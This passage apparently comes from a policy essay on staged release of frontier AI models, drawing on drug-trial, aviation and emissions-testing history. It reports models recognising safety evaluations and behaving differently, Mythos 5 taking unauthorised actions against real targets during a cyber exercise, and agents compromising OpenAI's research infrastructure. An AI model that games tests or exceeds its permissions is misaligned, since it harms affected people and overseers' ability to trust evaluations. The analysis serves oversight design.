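The 3.4 points left over for the largest companies could easily be due to chance. For smaller companies the gap is too big for that, and their phase 3 results jump in frequency at the 5% significance threshold, which suggests that some didn't report trials that fell short. Adda and colleagues think smaller companies may gain more from a good result and have less reputation to lose.

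The unexplained rise is only an indirect measure of cheating, because the calculation assumes that a drug would do about as well statistically in phase 3 as in a similar phase 2 trial. Phase 3 trials are usually larger, which makes a real effect easier to detect. But some drugs reach phase 3 because they were lucky in phase 2, and those will tend to do worse the second time. These two errors have opposite effects on the estimate, and it is hard to say which is larger.

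AI developers can repeat a test much more cheaply than a drug company can repeat a trial. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a noisy test, a developer that runs the test 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass to report. The developer could also test several saved versions of the model and report the best score, even if it releases a different version.

The remedy in medicine is to make companies register trials before they start and report the results afterwards. An AI developer could register the exact model version, the tests and the pass mark before the early stage, then report every run. That would let the regulator notice a missing result without knowing what it showed. The drug study also gives a reason to apply this duty to small developers, although the FRONTIER Act reserves its heavier requirements for the largest ones.

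### Choosing an easy evaluator

Boeing employees did some of the 737 MAX certification work on the FAA's behalf, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Delegation gives the FAA expertise it would struggle to hire, but it also meant Boeing employed some of the people checking its work.

AI developers currently have even more freedom, because they can usually decide who tests a model before release. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 in September without letting the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test it first, although it gave similar American organisations access. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out.

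There is little reason to think that Anthropic was looking for a more lenient evaluator, although AISI had published an unflattering report on Mythos 5 four weeks earlier. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations while it worked with the US government to expand access (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*), and AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. But a developer that did want a more lenient evaluator could also choose not to submit a model to AISI.

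Payment can also make auditors lenient. Khan points out that auditors have a conflict of interest when the company they audit hires and pays them, and suggests rotating auditors or having someone else select them. METR assessed the Mythos models without payment, which avoids part of this problem, though Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text.

Anthropic calls the wider problem "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, and that a common fund pay for their work. Suppose three evaluators would pass an unsafe model with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50%. A developer that knew this would choose the third. Random assignment cuts the chance of a pass to 27%, even if the regulator doesn't know which evaluator is lenient. It also removes an evaluator's incentive to be lenient,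 since leniency no longer attracts customers. But random assignment needs several good evaluators, and there aren't yet many for AI.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. European regulators later added tests on ordinary roads. An AI model could also pass a safety test by recognising it and behaving differently, even if no one at the company intended this, whereas a drug or an aircraft engine can't do so by itself.

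UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model may have considered this without believing it, and a model that believes it is being tested may still behave normally.

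Many models can tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed records of both to 12 models. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, while guessing would get 50%. The newest model from each of the three closed developers did best in its family. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found the same ability across 37 open models.

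Researchers agree less on how much this changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks involving simulated robots. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash appeared to suspect a test, it acted unsafely 24% of the time, compared with 39% otherwise. Two other open models differed in the same direction. But the paper found no systematic effect on outcomes overall, and the tasks that looked like tests may have been easier to handle safely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

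Anthropic's audits suggest the effect is growing. In 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked a belief about being tested to a specific choice by the model, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

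Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nobody real would be hurt. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

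Bad behaviour in a test is still a useful warning, but good behaviour is less reassuring because the model may have suspected it was being tested. Under the 3/n rule, 100,000 uses without an incident put the incident rate below 3 in 100,000. If the model suspected a test in 96% of those uses and always behaved well when it did, only 4,000 would count as evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit would rise to 75 in 100,000. This is close to a worst case, because AISI's 96% comes from alignment tests and the figure for ordinary customers' work is probably much lower.

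An early stage with real customers has an advantage over laboratory tests, as long as it resembles later use. The developer loses that advantage if those customers mostly run trial exercises. After general release, the developer should keep comparing the model's behaviour with its early record, and the regulator should be able to send the model back a stage if its behaviour gets worse.

### Checks that work without knowing the risk

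A regulator will often know less than the developer about how dangerous a model is, and both may be wrong. But the regulator can address several of these problems without knowing how dangerous the model is. An official can count a preview's users, confirm that enough independent partners used the model, look for registered tests with no reported result, and assign an evaluator by lot.

It is harder to decide whether a model is new. The regulator needs a decent measure of the model's abilities, though it doesn't need to know the model's total risk. A cruder rule could treat a model as new whenever it has had more than a set amount of additional training. The regulator could check this from computing records, but the rule would delay some harmless updates and miss dangerous changes to the software around a model.

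Paperwork cannot show that a model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test as when it does. Until researchers can measure this reliably, the safest protection is to limit what the model can do in the early stage. If a shop's AI model can pay out no more than $500,000 in refunds, that limit holds whether or not the model suspects a test.

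## Where the risk moves

A mandated order of release can lower one risk while raising several others. When a rule keeps a model from the public for a month, the developer's staff can still use it, and anyone given early access has abilities that others lack. Everyone else goes without the model or turns to a rival's.

### Into the developer

Staff can use an unreleased model to help build its successor. A hold on release may increase this work, because the computers that would have served customers are free for research.

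Anthropic's researchers were using Mythos Preview before the company announced its first outside partners in April. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March poll of 130 of them, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

AI has taken on more of the research since then. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate for August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself. These figures are rough because Claude models produced the ratings behind them.

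By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). By November, they were completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026). But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models.

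It is harder to tell how much all this speeds up progress. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a METR report that Anthropic commissioned. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It stressed that this was very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

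In July, OpenAI discovered that agents it was using internally had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. At Anthropic, automatic monitors blocked about one in 47,000 agent actions in August, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures. Agents took more than a billion actions that month, so the monitors blocked over 21,000. A second set of monitors flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review around 50 of them.

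If an undetected fault in one model affects the code or data used to train the next, the developer may build the fault into the next model before any outsider has used the first. Delaying public release makes this more likely, because customers might otherwise have noticed the fault.

### A wait between generations

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule for this internal stage in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of its five principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the abilities of future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

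Most of the rules in earlier sections apply when a model reaches someone outside the company. Amodei's proposed wait would apply even if the developer never released the model. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei also wants risk assessments whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and testing backed by the power to block internal training.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) took the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Anthropic also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

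At the same time, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Parekh says the pause will last until the classifiers that catch misuse improve. If that takes three months, Anthropic could use a finished model to help build its successor for about 11 weeks before the public could use the finished model.

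The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks both waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait.

Researchers could still make progress during a wait by using the previous model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the waits in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The exact numbers depend on speculative forecasting, but the reason the delays are small seems sound. If a new AI model arrives every three months, a 90-day wait keeps the research only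 about one generation behind.

OpenAI has some direct evidence of this kind of substitution. In the week after it restricted internal work on Astra in August, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used on other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop, which implies the total fell by only about 2%.

A wait could still prevent the worst case, in which an untested model starts improving its successor on the day its training ends. How much the wait helps depends on what the developer does during it. Amodei's gate requires only a wait, so a stricter rule would also make the developer finish specified tests and fix serious faults.

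The rule would also need a clear starting point. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early to respond to a specific incident.

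This is broader than Amodei's rule, which bars only research that makes future models more capable. The narrower rule lets safety researchers use the best model, but it is harder to enforce because the same work can improve both safety and capability. For example, a tool that finds errors in training code makes training safer and more productive. An evaluator inside the company could check the usage logs for such cases, though some would remain a matter of judgment.

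### Onto people who wait

Economists have studied the harm from delay most closely in medicine. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) examined the 1962 law that made American drug companies prove their drugs work. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 after it. Peltzman attributed the drop to the law, using the earlier relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs to estimate how many would have appeared without it.

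He then looked for a benefit. He reasoned that if many drugs sold before 1962 had been useless, doctors would have tried them and stopped prescribing them, and sales would have fallen, but he found little sign of this. He concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones, and estimated the net loss as equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

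Both steps are open to doubt. The number of new drugs had started to fall before the law passed, and it also fell in other countries. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had no such law. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On those figures, American regulation may have roughly doubled the cost of a new drug, and something else caused the rest of the decline.

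Sales are also a poor guide to whether a drug works, because many patients recover anyway. The FDA reviewed drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years. Peltzman was probably right that the law delayed or prevented some valuable drugs, but he underestimated how much patients gained from it.

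*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) addresses the more useful question of how strict approval should be for each disease. A conventional trial allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Lowering that chance means rejecting more drugs that do work, unless the trial is larger. The paper estimates the harm from each kind of mistake using data on the death and disability each disease causes, then calculates the approval threshold that minimises total expected harm.

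For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the usual standard. The calculation holds the supply of candidate drugs fixed. If the FDA accepted a 25% error rate, companies would probably submit weaker drugs, so the best threshold in practice may be lower. The general result is still convincing: people with a deadly problem and no alternative should accept more uncertainty.

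People waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the previous one, so they lose only the difference between the two for as long as the hold lasts. If a new model would save each of 10 million users one more minute a day than the old one, they lose 5 million hours in total over a 30-day hold, or half an hour each. If every model arrives 30 days late, users stay 30 days behind and don't fall further behind with each release, provided the hold doesn't also slow research.

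The loss is much larger for someone whose problem the old model can't solve. A small water utility might have no other way to find a flaw in its control software, and a patient with a rare disease might get a diagnosis only from the new model. The drug evidence supports giving such users early access, much as expanded access does for seriously ill patients. Releasing a model's harmless abilities first, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, reduces the loss for everyone else.

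A regulator tends to underestimate the losses from delay. If it allows the release of a harmful model, the victims can complain, but a patient who would have received a better diagnosis from a delayed model doesn't know it. Requiring the regulator to publish even a rough estimate of the harm from each delay would help a little.

### To other suppliers and countries

Users who can't get a model legally may find another way to reach it. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose, as did use of the anonymous network Tor. This suggests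 that a block limited to one country can lose much of its effect within days.

Companies have also delayed or withheld AI products in places with strict rules. In May 2023 Google released its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries but not in the European Union, where it launched in July after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its models that could process images, citing uncertainty about the EU's rules. Neither case involved a mandated order of release, but both show that a developer can leave a strict jurisdiction until later. People in other countries then encounter the faults first, whether or not their governments have agreed to that.

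It is less clear whether the American restrictions of June 2026 drove customers to foreign models. RUSI predicts that the restrictions will push other countries towards open-weight and national models. It cites a British group of companies that plans a "fully sovereign" model, and new European plans for home-grown AI tools. But some of its examples predate the restrictions. Chile had announced Latam-GPT in February, and Chinese open models were already popular because they are cheap and easy to adapt. A count of customers who left Anthropic during the 19-day shutdown would be much better evidence than these announcements.

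Predictions about competitors have a mixed record so far. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw "zero chance" of a slowdown and said that Elon Musk would never slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Parekh reports that when Amodei published a call to slow down in September, Musk endorsed it within hours. Endorsing a slowdown is easy, though, and Giansiracusa may still be right about what companies do.

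*When AI builds itself* argues that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A 90-day hold on public release could therefore use up a quarter to a half of the American lead in what customers can buy. It would reduce the research lead much less, because the developer could keep using the model internally. A wait on internal research would reduce the technical lead without affecting customers' access.

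A government can limit this displacement by applying the same order to every model offered in its market, including foreign ones, so that a company gains nothing by moving its headquarters. It can also lift a hold once an equally capable model is available elsewhere. International agreements would help more, but each side would need to check that the other was complying, and Anthropic says training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

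### To those admitted early

The NSA's use of EternalBlue, a hacking tool that predates these models, shows a risk of early access. For more than five years, the agency used it to exploit a flaw in Windows, the Washington Post reported in 2017. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw only when it feared that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch that March, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online. In May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. Keeping the flaw secret had given the agency an advantage over its targets but left other Windows users exposed when the tool leaked.

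A government preview of AI models could recreate this on a larger scale. The NSA both defends American systems and spies on foreign ones, so its staff would have a reason to withhold some of the flaws a model found during the preview. The United States has an official process for deciding which flaws to disclose, but its individual decisions are secret. A stricter rule could require officials to report every flaw found during a preview to the software's maintainers within days. Any exception would need a senior official's signature and a report to Congress.

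Early access also increases the risk of theft if the government or a partner holds its own copy of the weights. Even a leading developer has many weak points. According to Parekh, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computers.

Suppose each site with a copy of the model has a 2% chance per year of having it stolen. Five extra sites add about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of theft during a 30-day review. If they keep their copies for a full year, they add almost 10 points. Requiring the sites to delete their copies after the review would therefore reduce the risk more than shortening the review by a week. Testing the model on the developer's own computers would avoid the extra copies.

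Early access also gives power to those who get it legitimately. RUSI argues that trusted-partner status can help a company win government contracts and keep competitors out. It also warns that AI developers without a shared standard have to negotiate with the government one at a time, which makes them easier to pressure. A government could give one developer a quick review in return for a favour, and outsiders would have trouble proving it.

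The developer gets the longest head start. If Mythos Preview made Anthropic's researchers even twice as productive, the company widened its lead by using the model internally while keeping it from rivals. A better model would give a larger advantage from the same month of exclusive use. Disclosing who has access and capping the period of exclusive use would limit this advantage. Amodei's wait would also limit it, because it would stop the developer from using a temporary advantage to build a better successor during the hold.

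### When a 30-day hold helps

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects trade off. A developer has finished a model that will be replaced on a fixed date, so a 30-day hold removes 30 days of public use. Without the hold, public misuse would cause 2 units of harm a day. During the hold, 40% of that harm happens anyway because people use other models instead. The hold therefore prevents 2 × 0.6 × 30 = 36 units.

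Internal use normally carries an expected harm of 1 unit a day, mostly from a small chance of something very serious. During the hold, the developer moves spare computing power to research, which raises internal use by half. If the risk rises in proportion, this adds 15 units of expected harm over the hold. Users lose benefits worth 15 units while they wait, and early access for the government and partners adds 3 units of theft risk. After subtracting these losses, the hold has a net benefit of 3 units.

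| Case | Misuse prevented | Change in internal risk | Cost to users and theft risk | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 36 | +15 | 18 | +3 |
| 70% of the misuse moves to other models | 18 | +15 | 18 | −15 |
| Internal use is three times as dangerous | 36 | +45 | 18 | −27 |
| The old model is nearly as good, so users lose only 3 units | 36 | +15 | 6 | +15 |
| The hold also bars research on more capable models | 36 | −24 | 18 | +42 |

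The last row assumes that such research accounts for 80% of the normal internal risk and that the other internal uses don't grow. The estimate is somewhat too favourable, because staff would move some of the research to older models, which also carry risks. It also leaves out the drawbacks of slower research. Even so, applying the hold to internal research improves the result more than any other change in the table.

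More generally, let m be the daily harm from misuse, s the share that moves to other suppliers, r the normal daily risk from internal use and x the proportional increase in that use during the hold. If d is the daily loss to users and w the daily risk from early access, the hold helps when m(1 − s) > rx + d + w. The length of the hold doesn't matter here because each daily rate is assumed to be constant. In practice, testers find the easiest faults first, so further testing brings less benefit while the harms and losses continue, and a hold that is worthwhile for 30 days may not be for 90.

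A regulator could find x from usage records, and OpenAI's figures for August suggest that developers quickly find new uses for spare computing power. It could roughly estimate d from surveys and sales data. The risk from internal use, r, is the hardest to estimate because it depends on rare events that happen inside companies, where outsiders can see little. If r is large, a hold that covers only public release could easily do more harm than good.
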